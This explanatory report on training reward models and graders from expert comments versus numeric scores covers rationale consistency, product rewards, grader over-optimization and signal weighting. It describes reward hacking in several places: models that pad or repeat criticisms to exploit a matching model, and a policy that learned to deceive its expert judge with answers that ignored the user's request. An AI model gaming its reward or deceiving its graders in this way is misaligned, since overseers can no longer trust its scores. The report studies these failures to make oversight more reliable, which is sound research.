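If the human comments mention a fatal error, only that error counts. Suppose the expert comments that the drug trial counts forty patients twice. A critique that mentions the double-counting and one other key argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the credit. If the critique adds a third key argument, its F1 falls to exactly 0.5 and the critique earns no credit, even if all three arguments are correct.

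The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model this way and tested it on seven benchmarks. They report overall accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained on labels alone. But the seven published results average 63.4%, so the comments added 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The improvement is small but appears on all seven benchmarks.

The same correction weakens the case for withholding credit when the label is wrong. Without that rule the average was 62.8%, so the rule added 0.6 points instead of 2.0. The team also found that training stalled in its later stages without the rule, which may be the better argument for using it.

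A larger version with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%. Two other reward models built on the same base model averaged 70.4% and 70.1%, but they had different training data, so the comparison can't show how much the comments helped.

### Pairs that nobody commented on

Only 36,255 of the team's 164,062 training pairs had human comments. The team used those pairs to train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if people had commented on the pair. On pairs without comments, they add this predicted reward when the label is correct.

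The team tested this by hiding the comments on half of HelpSteer3. When they rewarded reasons that matched the comments on one half and only correct labels on the other, the reward model did worse than when they rewarded only correct labels on both halves. They suggest that the two kinds of reward conflicted. Using MetaRM on the half without comments raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 55.5% for one base model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for another.

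Those gains depended partly on updating MetaRM throughout training. The reward model's critiques change as it learns, and a MetaRM trained only on early critiques becomes less accurate. With a frozen MetaRM, the averages were 54.9% and 62.7%.

The team also tried using MetaRM's prediction on the second half without checking the label. One base model did slightly better than with both signals (55.8%), but the other fell to 61.4%. An AI system's estimate of what people would have written is apparently too unreliable to use without the label.

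### One reason at a time

Comparing a long comment with a critique as a whole may hide which of the comment's points match. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split the human comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 answer pairs into separate reasons, about four per pair. They then asked 19 language models to choose between the answers in each pair and list five reasons in order of importance.

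Another language model scored how well each of these reasons matched each human one, from 0 to 1. A reason could match only one human reason, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit for several specific ones. The team calls the result rationale consistency:

$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching can produce. If people give four reasons and the model fully matches one and half-matches another, its consistency on that pair is 1.5/4, or 0.375.

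In one pair, the user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 and a message about playing in advance. The annotators preferred answer B for these reasons:

- Answer A never mentioned the game's name.
- It used hashtags.
- It went over 100 characters.
- Answer B left out playing in advance, which counted against it.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. Of the four human reasons, o3 gave all but the one about hashtags, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji and clear labels. It also credited B for a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length.

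Over the whole dataset, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Binghai Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's fault, giving the right label for the wrong reason, "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals, and nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

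The best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The team takes this as evidence that AI can't yet replace human annotators, but doesn't report how well one annotator's reasons match another's. Expert reviewers of the same NIH applications showed no agreement in their written evaluations, so 0.4 might not be far below what people would achieve.

The measure is fairly reliable. Two different matching models gave nearly identical results, and the 19 models ranked similarly on a separate set of creative-writing pairs that other people had annotated. But those checks don't show that a model with a higher score has better reasons.

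### Multiplying the two signals

Binghai Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on these reasons. Their reward is the product of a score for the reasons and a score for the label, which is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for the reasons is called average precision:

$$AP=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j\in M}P_j$$

$H$ is the number of human reasons, $M$ is the set of positions in the model's list that hold a matching reason, and $P_j$ is the share of the first $j$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the model matches two of them, with the matches first and third on its list, it scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matches are fourth and fifth, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. The model therefore scores higher by putting its best reasons first.

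Multiplying penalizes a right label with a wrong reason more than adding does. The next table shows the GRPO advantages for four critiques of the same pair, assuming $\lambda$ is 1 and the critique with a matching reason has an average precision of 0.5.

| Critique | Label only | Added credit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, matching reason | +0.58 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Right label, wrong reason | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
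| Right label, wrong reason | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong label | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Label-only training makes the two critiques with the right label but the wrong reason more likely, while the product makes them less likely. However, the product gives these critiques zero, the same as critiques with the wrong label. If none of the four critiques had a matching reason, all four would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair, whereas the added credit would still teach it which label was right.

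The product reward improved accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The paper's text reports gains of 3 and 7 points for the larger model, but these results show gains of 2.2 and 6.3. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so 6.3 points is about 22 pairs, and each gain seems to come from a single training run. Still, both models improved on both benchmarks. A policy trained with the larger reward model also scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the label-only version.

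### What label-only training does to critiques

Training a reward model on labels alone can make its reasons worse. In the same study, label-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, a subject the model wasn't trained on. Training on both labels and reasons raised it to 0.37 on HelpSteer3 but only to 0.25 on creative writing, where the benefit was mainly avoiding the decline.

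The share of the label-only model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other also rose from 18% to 62%. Binghai Wang and colleagues suspect that the model picks a winner first and then finds something in it to praise. With the product reward, one-sided praise almost disappeared, but this is less impressive because the team had told GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors when it split up the human comments. Praise could hardly ever match a human reason, so it earned little reward.

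Lai and colleagues partly confirm the decline. Label-only training raised the share of correct labels that came with flawed critiques from 40% to 47% in a 14-billion-parameter model, but barely changed it in an 8-billion-parameter one. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the label is correct and the critique covers the main reason, cut the larger model's share to 29%.

### Gaming the match

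Both Wang teams found that a reward model could exploit the credit given for its reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, since any of them might match a human comment and extra ones carried no penalty. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results fell, a clear case of over-optimization, so they switched to F1, which penalises extra criticisms.

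Late in longer training runs, the model found another trick, which was to repeat the same criticism. Repetition shouldn't raise F1 if the arguments are counted properly, so the model was probably exploiting counting mistakes by the language model that did the matching. The team then had the matching model check for repetition first and give a score of zero if it found any. This prevents repetition, but a model under the same training pressure may find other tricks.

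When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its reasons, its labels stopped following from its critiques. The reward did not depend on the label, so training did not push the model toward correct labels.

Multiplying by the label solves that problem, but with average precision, as with recall, adding a reason to the end of the list can raise the reward and will hardly ever lower it. The team limited the models to five reasons in testing but not in training. They don't report that the models padded their lists, but anyone who uses this reward for longer runs should watch for it.

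### Agreeing with people or being right

All these methods reward a critique for resembling a reference, which it can do without being true. In the advert example, o3 lost a point for not objecting to hashtags, which many advertisers use. Annotators may also miss a flaw, or choose an answer by instinct and think of reasons afterwards. A reward model trained on such comments could learn to sound like an annotator.

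AI-written references have the same problem. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for datasets that contained only labels, after seeing the label. It also combined the human comments on each HelpSteer3 pair into a single reference, then judged whether models' critiques, including its own, matched the references. By this test, Gemini 3 Pro's critiques were flawed for 5.6% of the HelpSteer3 pairs it labeled correctly, compared with 11.7% for the next best model. Some of that lead probably comes from Gemini 3 Pro both preparing the references and judging the critiques.

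There is some evidence that models trained on human reasons learn more than how to imitate them. JudgeBench labels its pairs by objective correctness, so a model can't score well there just by sounding human. Zongqi Wang and colleagues also tested whether critiques were useful by having Gemini 2.5 Pro edit answers based only on the critiques. With critiques from the model that had learned from comments, 87.2% of the answers to a set of coding problems were right, compared with 82.3% for the label-only model. On maths problems the difference was smaller, 68.4% against 67.0%.

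A deeper problem is that each of these rewards treats the human label as correct. Suppose the expert prefers the flawed drug-trial analysis because it is well written, but mentions the double-counting in the comments. A reward model that spots the double-counting and therefore chooses the other analysis gets no reward, while one that mentions it and still chooses the flawed analysis can get the full reward. The methods can make a reward model's reasons more like people's, but they can't correct a label that contradicts the expert's comments, and they may teach the model the same contradiction.

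### Errors with a known answer

Researchers can plant an error themselves instead of relying on annotators' reasons. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write a correct and a flawed answer to each of 2,092 questions in subjects such as medicine, law and maths. The flawed answer contained an invented fact, reversed logic or an exaggerated claim, or left out a necessary qualification. Seven AI judges chose between the answers and explained their choices.

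Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read 100 critiques from each judge, all with correct verdicts, and counted a critique as sound only if it identified the planted error. Critiques that just called the other answer "more accurate" or found a different error failed. Of the 700 critiques, 622 passed.

A human annotator reviewed all 78 critiques that Claude had failed and thought that 10 should have passed, most of them about missing qualifications. Counting those 10 as sound would bring the share of sound critiques to about 90%. The annotator could see Claude's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement, and reviewed only 42 of the critiques that had passed.

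This is much better than the 26–44% of flawed critiques in the HelpSteer3 examples, but the task was easier. The answers differed by one planted error, and most judges chose correctly more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error. On a harder subset, the share of sound critiques ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Those percentages seem to come from about a dozen critiques or fewer per judge, and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so we can't use them to rank the judges.

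The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because every pair contains a flawed answer. A judge that always criticizes missing qualifications would sometimes name the right error by luck. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) addresses this problem in a test of whether judges detect that an answer cites an outdated document. A judge gets credit only if it names the document and states that a newer one has replaced it. This test also includes correct answers to measure how often the judge finds fault with them.

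### Checking reasons without a reference

Planted errors work for testing, but engineers also need to check critiques of ordinary answers that nobody has commented on. Asking an AI judge directly whether a critique is correct doesn't work well. In the check on 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 45 correctly when it could compare them with human comments, but only 36 without them. GPT-4o mini judged only 13 correctly, fewer than expected from random guessing.

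Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, break the question into smaller ones. Their system checks whether the evidence in a critique supports its claims, whether the critique covers the important differences between the answers, and whether its claims are enough to justify the label. It combines the results as

$$q=(S\times C\times D)^{1/3},$$

where $S$, $C$ and $D$ are the scores for soundness, coverage and support for the decision. A critique that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, while an ordinary average would give it 0.63, so good coverage can't make up for an unsupported verdict.

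The system ranks any critique with the right label above any with the wrong one, and uses $q$ for the remaining comparisons. Sun and colleagues trained two small reward models on these rankings. Their accuracy was 2.7 and 3.7 points higher on RM-Bench, and 3.7 and 3.5 points higher on JudgeBench, than with label-only training on the same data. The method needs human labels but no human comments. Language models do the checking, and if they overlook the double-counted patients, a critique that also overlooks them can still get full marks for coverage.

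The wording of the question matters too. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but their ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating explanations that would help the person succeed from those that wouldn't.

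The judges did much better when asked whether following the explanation would get the request approved. Given one explanation that would work and one that wouldn't, GPT-6 Luna rated the first higher 97% of the time. Another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, did so only 67% of the time. The researchers could tell which judge was more accurate only because they had an exact way to check what would work.

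## Training against graders that learned from comments or from scores

Human comments made reward models somewhat more accurate, but a reward model that does well on a fixed benchmark can still train a policy badly. The policy keeps changing its answers to earn more reward, and the reward model may not stay accurate on the new ones. Ye and Benton (2026) make the most direct comparison of comments and scores in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained graders on an expert's comments, its scores or both, and then trained policies on the graders' rewards.

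### An expert, a grader and a policy

Ye and Benton's method is meant for work that experts can judge well but only in small quantities. A policy may produce 100,000 answers during training, far more than a human expert could read. The expert instead evaluates a few thousand answers, a cheaper model learns to grade as the expert would, and the policy trains on that model's scores.

Language models served as the policy, the grader and the expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The grader and the policy started as the same model. For each answer, the expert wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about the score and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

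A grader goes out of date as the policy starts to write answers unlike those the grader learned from. So every few hundred training steps, the researchers had the expert evaluate a new batch of the policy's answers and then updated the grader.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{E_{\text{trained}}-E_{\text{start}}}{E_{\text{max}}-E_{\text{start}}}$$

The expert's average score is $E_{\text{start}}$ for the policy before training, $E_{\text{trained}}$ for the policy trained against the grader, and $E_{\text{max}}$ for the best policy the researchers could produce. On the story task, the best policy gained 39 points, so recovering 80% of the gap means gaining about 31. Training against a grader that had the expert's instructions but had learned nothing from the expert's evaluations recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans.

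### What each grader learned from

Some graders learned to reproduce the expert's comments and score. Others learned by context distillation, in which the grader read a story along with the expert's evaluation of it, then wrote its own evaluation. The researchers discarded evaluations that mentioned the expert's and trained the grader to produce the rest from the story alone. One variant gave the grader the expert's comments and score, and another gave it only the comments. A final grader learned from the scores alone and predicted a number without writing anything.

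In the comments-only variant, the grader learned from text-implied scores, which it had to infer from the expert's comments. The table gives the results for stories.

| What the grader learned from | Expert evaluations at the start | Added at each update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and scores | 20,000 | 10,000 | Whole gap recovered |
| Comments and scores | 9,000 | 4,500 | About 80% recovered |
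| Comments and scores | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% recovered |
| Comments and scores, by context distillation | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% recovered |
| Comments only, by context distillation | 3,000 | 1,500 | About 80% recovered |
| Scores only | 20,000 | 10,000 | Over-optimized within 200 steps, every time |

The comments-only grader did as well as graders that also saw the scores. The score-only grader soon failed, although it started with more than six times as many expert evaluations. Scores alone are cheaper to collect, because an expert who doesn't have to write comments can evaluate more stories in a day, but here the extra scores didn't make up for the missing comments.

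This is good evidence that text-implied scores can replace given scores in training, but it comes from a favourable case. The expert had instructions to base its score on its critique, so the two probably seldom disagreed. It also wrote at length and had no reason to soften its comments to protect a colleague's feelings. A grader that learned from hospital supervisors' lists of adjectives would have far less information to learn from.

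Comments helped much less when the researchers put them in the grader's instructions instead of training on them. Grading guides and sample evaluations recovered at most about 35% of the gap on either task, and on research plans they did no better than the plain grader. But training on too few examples made the story grader agree less with the expert. Even the smallest run in the table began with 3,000 evaluations, which would take a human expert 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

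### Watching a grader go wrong

With the score-only grader, the policy's reward kept rising while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. Each update made the grader agree with the expert again, but the policy soon produced new stories that the grader overrated.

Ye and Benton tracked this with a correlation. For each prompt, they compared the advantages that the policy's answers would receive from the expert with those they received from the grader, then averaged over prompts:

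$$\rho=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\operatorname{corr}(A_{\text{expert}},A_{\text{grader}})\big]$$

A single disagreement can sharply lower this measure. The rewards from the scores and from the comments differed on only one of the four drug-trial analyses, yet their correlation was 0.13.

In theory, a small training step should raise the expert's score whenever the expert's and grader's advantages are positively correlated. But the researchers found that their estimates usually predicted progress even while the expert's score was falling. They suspect that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly. A clear estimate of the correlation also takes about 1,000 expert evaluations, so a pipeline with limited access to the expert can't check it often.

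### The expert's own scores set the upper limit

The policy that set the upper limit, $E_{\text{max}}$, trained on scores alone. Ye and Benton had the expert score every answer the policy wrote and used those scores as the reward. The best graders trained on comments matched that result but did not exceed it, so these results don't show that comments are a better training signal than scores.

An expert's score makes a good reward because the expert has read the story. Problems arise when a weaker model has to predict scores for stories the expert never sees. If one story gets a 72 and another a 58, the reason might be the plot, the dialogue or just the length. Some of the difference may also be noise, since the expert's repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A grader that relies on length may predict many scores correctly until a policy starts writing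 long, bad stories. A comment such as "the ending contradicts the opening" rules out many of these wrong explanations. So the comments probably mattered because a weaker model had to learn the expert's judgment.

The expert wrote its critique before choosing a score, so writing also helped to produce the scores. The upper limit therefore doesn't measure how well a policy would do with scores from an expert that wrote no critiques. The limit also depends partly on the researchers' judgment, because longer training made the policies' answers too similar and the researchers decided by hand where to stop.

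Ye and Benton acknowledge that using an AI as the expert is a simplification, that they studied only two tasks, and that they ran each method only once or twice. They tested the score-only grader only on stories. Claude was the expert that taught the graders and also judged the final policies, so the results show that the policies learned to do well by Claude's judgment, which human readers might not share.

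### Does writing before scoring explain the difference?

Unlike the other graders, the score-only grader never learned from the expert's comments and gave a number without first writing an evaluation. Perhaps any grader that writes before scoring is harder to exploit, whatever it learned from. Zongqi Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human comments, but their results don't settle this, because the label-only versions also wrote critiques and the team mainly tested accuracy.

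Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the missing combination, a grader that reasons in writing but learns only from scores. Their expert was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The table shows how well some of their graders agreed with the expert on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha), and what happened when policies trained against those graders.

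| What the grader learned from | Reasons before scoring | Size (parameters) | Agreement with expert | Expert's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | No | 14 billion | 0.88 | Over-optimized |
| Scores, with the expert's criteria for each request | No | 14 billion | 0.90 | Over-optimized |
| Scores | Yes | 8 billion | 0.86 | Over-optimized |
| The expert's reasoning and scores | Yes | 4 billion | 0.86 | High scores |
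| The expert's reasoning and scores | Yes | 8 billion | 0.89 | High scores |

To prevent over-optimization, the graders had to learn from the expert's reasoning, not just reason before scoring, which supports Ye and Benton's reading of their result. Agreement with the expert on fixed examples doesn't explain the difference, because the 4-billion-parameter grader agreed slightly less than the two 14-billion-parameter graders did. The amount of reasoning also seemed to matter. Training against a grader that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens led to more over-optimization than training against one that used about 200, though the briefer grader also agreed less with the expert to begin with.

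The high scores in the last two rows didn't reflect good answers. Liu and colleagues read the output of one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the expert with answers that didn't do what the user had asked. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a creative-writing benchmark where this small policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The expert still failed to detect the trick after the team rewrote its instructions to warn about it.

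A grader that learns an expert's reasoning can also learn the expert's blind spots. Ye and Benton's results carry the same risk because they measured success by the expert's score. Having a grader write out its own reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate grades either. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies whose accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero while a grader that reasons in writing gave them full marks.

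*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides more evidence that a grader's protection does not come from writing first. Its graders learned to choose the better of two stories from a larger model's verdicts, without seeing any reasons. Graders that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. But in seven of eight comparisons, policies trained against graders that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the larger model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with AI judges likewise found little benefit from putting the critique before the verdict.

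The answer-only side's lead may not mean that its stories were better. The larger model came from the same family as the graders and also answered without reasoning, so it may have shared the answer-only graders' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side's story in 42, no better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that side's best policy began with the same line.

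In the study, several policies trained against answer-only graders peaked after more than 400 steps, which is a reason not to treat 200 steps as a general limit for graders that learn without comments. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the training method was different, but a grader trained without reasons can evidently remain useful for some time.

### Training a policy on the comments themselves

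A policy can also learn from comments without a grader to turn them into rewards. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) call their version a feedback-conditional policy in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*.

1. The policy answers many questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, comments on the answers.
2. The researchers put each comment in front of its question and train the policy to write the answer that earned the comment.
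3. They then put a favourable comment in front of each question, and the policy writes an answer to fit it.
4. GPT-5-nano comments on these new answers, and the policy trains on the new pairs.

Bad answers are useful in this method, because the policy learns which comments they attract. In the ideal case, training leads to

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, comment})\propto P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})\times P(\text{comment}\mid\text{question, answer}).$$

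Suppose a policy writes a sound drug-trial analysis 20% of the time, and an expert writes "the main comparison is valid" about 90% of sound analyses and 10% of flawed ones. If we ask the policy for an analysis that deserves this comment, the share of sound ones rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the expert is lenient and writes it about half of the flawed ones, the share rises to only 31%. A comment such as "easy to follow", which fits both kinds equally well, leaves the share at 20%. Lenient comments therefore weaken this method even though nobody converts them into scores.

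Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models that learned from scores or from correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests and three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Comments, without the last two steps | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
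| GRPO with scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers, then GRPO with scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, all steps | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method roughly tied with the best score-based training on both sets of tests. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) had earlier reported that training on textual feedback matched a standard reward-based method on summarisation while using 20% of the samples.

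The title's "without scalar rewards" is accurate, but the researchers still used scores and correctness labels. They kept only questions that had received both right and wrong answers. GPT-5-nano could see the correct final answer when it wrote its comments, and the researchers used its scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

That last step could cause trouble if a score and its comments disagreed. Because the expert gave the flawed drug-trial analysis 8 out of 10, the pipeline would class the review as favourable and then ask the policy for analyses that deserve the same review. A policy that had learned the method well would then produce analyses that count patients twice. Choosing the favourable comments by reading them, rather than by their scores, would avoid this.

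Luo and colleagues suggest that comments also protect against gaming, because GPT-5-nano's scores rose less for their policy than for the policy trained on those scores, while accuracy was about the same. Part of the larger rise may well have reflected no real improvement, but it did not visibly reduce accuracy during the experiment.

### Mixed comments

The trained policy could use some of the detail in a mixed comment. On a maths test, it reached 68.5% accuracy with a wholly favourable comment and 17.1% with a wholly unfavourable one. With a comment describing the answer as correct and clear but containing unnecessary code, 74.3% of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the favourable comment.

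However, the policy didn't fully separate the parts of that comment. Accuracy fell to 53.9%, even though the comment described a correct answer. Answers with code may have been wrong more often in the training data, or the complaint may have signalled a weaker answer overall. Luo and colleagues published results for only one comment of each type, so the exact wording could also have affected the result.

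The quality of the comments made a modest difference. When GPT-5-nano imitated casual users, with remarks such as "I am confused", accuracy on the maths tests was 2.5 points lower than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. But GPT-5-nano knew the right answer, which real users often don't, so its casual comments were vaguer than the professional ones but probably not much less accurate.

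Favourable comments can also push training in a bad direction. When some comments praised concise answers, the policy wrote shorter ones. These probably earned more praise for concision, and the answers kept getting shorter. The researchers fixed this by removing comments about length. Although no reward model was involved, the result resembled over-optimization, because the policy did better on one easily satisfied part of the feedback and worse on the rest.

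### When the comments are wrong

Luo and colleagues assume the comments are not deceptive. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy trained on whole critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

Some newer methods reduce this risk by letting a score decide whether a comment has helped. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a policy answer a question, read a critique and try again. They then trained it to give the second answer straight away, using the advantage

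$$A=r_{\text{second}}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{first}}),$$

where $r_{\text{second}}$ is the revised answer's reward and the mean covers the policy's first attempts. If a bad critique makes the answer worse than the average first attempt, the advantage is negative and training discourages the revision. This method beat GRPO on puzzles, maths and creative writing, as did another that trained the policy to predict the critique.

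*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses comments only when every answer to a maths problem is wrong, because GRPO provides no learning signal in that case. The comment guides a new set of attempts, and the policy learns from them only if an automatic checker finds at least one correct. Accuracy averaged 46.3% over eight tests, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The critique-prediction method from Song and colleagues reached 39.1% in the same comparison, so that method's advantage over GRPO doesn't seem to hold everywhere.

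Relying on the score over the comments makes sense in maths, where a checker can verify the final answer. It is riskier when the score is an expert's opinion. Suppose the first drafts of the drug-trial analysis average 7 out of 10 because the expert likes clear writing. A critique leads the policy to remove the double-counting, but the new version is harder to read and gets a 6. Song and colleagues' method gives this version an advantage of −1, so training discourages the correction.

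*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of wrong comments. The researchers gave an agent in a simple simulated environment written advice on whether to keep or change each action, and reversed some of the advice at random. Training still worked when only 70% of the advice was right, compared with 50% by chance. But these errors were random, and comments with a consistent bias, such as politeness or leniency, could do more harm at the same accuracy.

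None of these experiments deliberately pairs comments with scores that contradict them, but Ye and Benton's set-up would suit such a test. Researchers could raise the expert's scores for some flawed stories without changing its comments, train one grader on the altered scores and another on the comments, and have the unaltered expert judge the resulting policies. They could then reverse the experiment by softening the comments and leaving the scores unchanged.

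## How much weight each signal should get in an oversight pipeline

A pipeline that has both an evaluator's numeric score for an output and a score inferred from the written comments can combine them instead of choosing one. The best weights depend on how large each signal's errors are and whether the two tend to be wrong together. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how to set the weights.

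### A weighted average of score and comments

Let $q$ be an output's true quality, on a scale where outputs average 0 and have a variance of 1. The score $s$ and the text-implied score $t$ each equal quality plus an error:

$$s=q+e_s,\qquad t=q+e_t$$

Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variance is 1 for the numeric score and 0.5 for the text-implied score. These variances are only illustrative. In some settings the numeric score is probably more accurate, and it would then get more weight.

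The best estimate weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The score has a precision of 1 and the text-implied score a precision of 2. What we knew before the evaluation, that outputs average 0 with a variance of 1, also has a precision of 1. The estimate is therefore

$$\hat q=\frac{(1\times 0)+(1\times s)+(2\times t)}{1+1+2}=\frac{s+2t}{4}.$$

If the score is 1.5 and the text-implied score is −0.5, the estimate is 0.125, slightly above average. Dividing by 4 instead of 3 pulls the estimate towards the average to account for extreme evaluations being partly luck. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the same problem in forecasting, traces weights based on error variances to Bates and Granger (1969).

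Independent errors are the least realistic assumption, since the same person usually gives both signals. An expert charmed by clear writing may be too kind in the score and in the comments. If the two errors have a covariance of $c$, the best weights are in the ratio

$$\text{score}:\text{text}=(0.5-c):(1-c).$$

When $c$ reaches 0.5, a correlation of 0.71, the score gets no weight because it amounts to the text-implied score with extra noise. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the text should get more than four times the score's weight.

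### Choosing the best of several outputs

Many pipelines have a policy write several outputs and keep the one with the best evaluation. In this model, the best of 16 outputs has an average true quality of 1.77. A pipeline can't measure true quality, so the output it keeps has a lower average.

| How the pipeline picks one of 16 outputs | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Score only | 1.25 |
| Text-implied score only | 1.44 |
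| Both, with the weights the wrong way round | 1.44 |
| Both, with equal weights | 1.51 |
| Both, with the best weights | 1.53 |

These figures assume independent errors. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the best weights give 1.46, hardly better than the text alone.

Weighting the signals equally loses very little in an oversight pipeline. Forecasters often find that a plain average beats weights estimated from data, and *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Smith and Wallis's explanation. When the best weights are close to equal, errors in estimating them can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights would improve it. An engineer with only a few dozen expert evaluations may therefore do better with a plain average, unless one signal is clearly much worse.

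Selecting outputs by score also creates mismatches between scores and comments. The winning output's score averages 2.50, but its true quality and its text-implied score both average 1.25. The comments on winning outputs will therefore look harsher than the scores even if no evaluator was lenient, so anyone measuring leniency should include the outputs that the pipeline rejected.

Some real results fit the model quite well. Zhang and colleagues had AI judges pick the best of several answers to medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points when the judges chose from four answers and 17.2 points when they chose from 40. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the gain should slightly more than double, as it did.

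The model also predicts that a judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.7 will capture 70% of the gain available from perfect selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested five judges on 500 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judges' correlations with reference scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and the judges captured between 19% and 69% of the available gain.

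Those correlations compare answers to the same prompt. Correlations across all prompts are higher because they also reflect differences in how good the answers to each prompt tend to be, which don't help a judge choose between answers to one prompt. In Landesberg's main test of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores but only 0.27 within prompts, and GPT-5 captured 21% of the gain. Basing the score's weight on the 0.47 would set it too high. In a pilot where one model wrote all the candidates, as in GRPO, the overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured just 2% of the gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little.

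Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it which of two answers was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. But ordinary scores did better in a stricter test that used four candidates and accounted for the extra computation.

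### Leniency and ties in GRPO

In GRPO, leniency that adds the same amount to every reward cancels out, as does politeness that raises every text-implied score equally, but uneven leniency does not. Suppose four drug-trial analyses deserve 6, 5, 4 and 2, but the expert gives the last one a 10 because it reads well.

| Analysis | Deserved score | Advantage | Given score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
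| First | 6 | +1.18 | 6 | −0.11 |
| Second | 5 | +0.51 | 5 | −0.55 |
| Third | 4 | −0.17 | 4 | −0.99 |
| Fourth | 2 | −1.52 | 10 | +1.65 |

Training now discourages the best analysis, even though its score was correct. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses the general effect, in which the differences between the other answers' advantages shrink towards zero as one reward grows.

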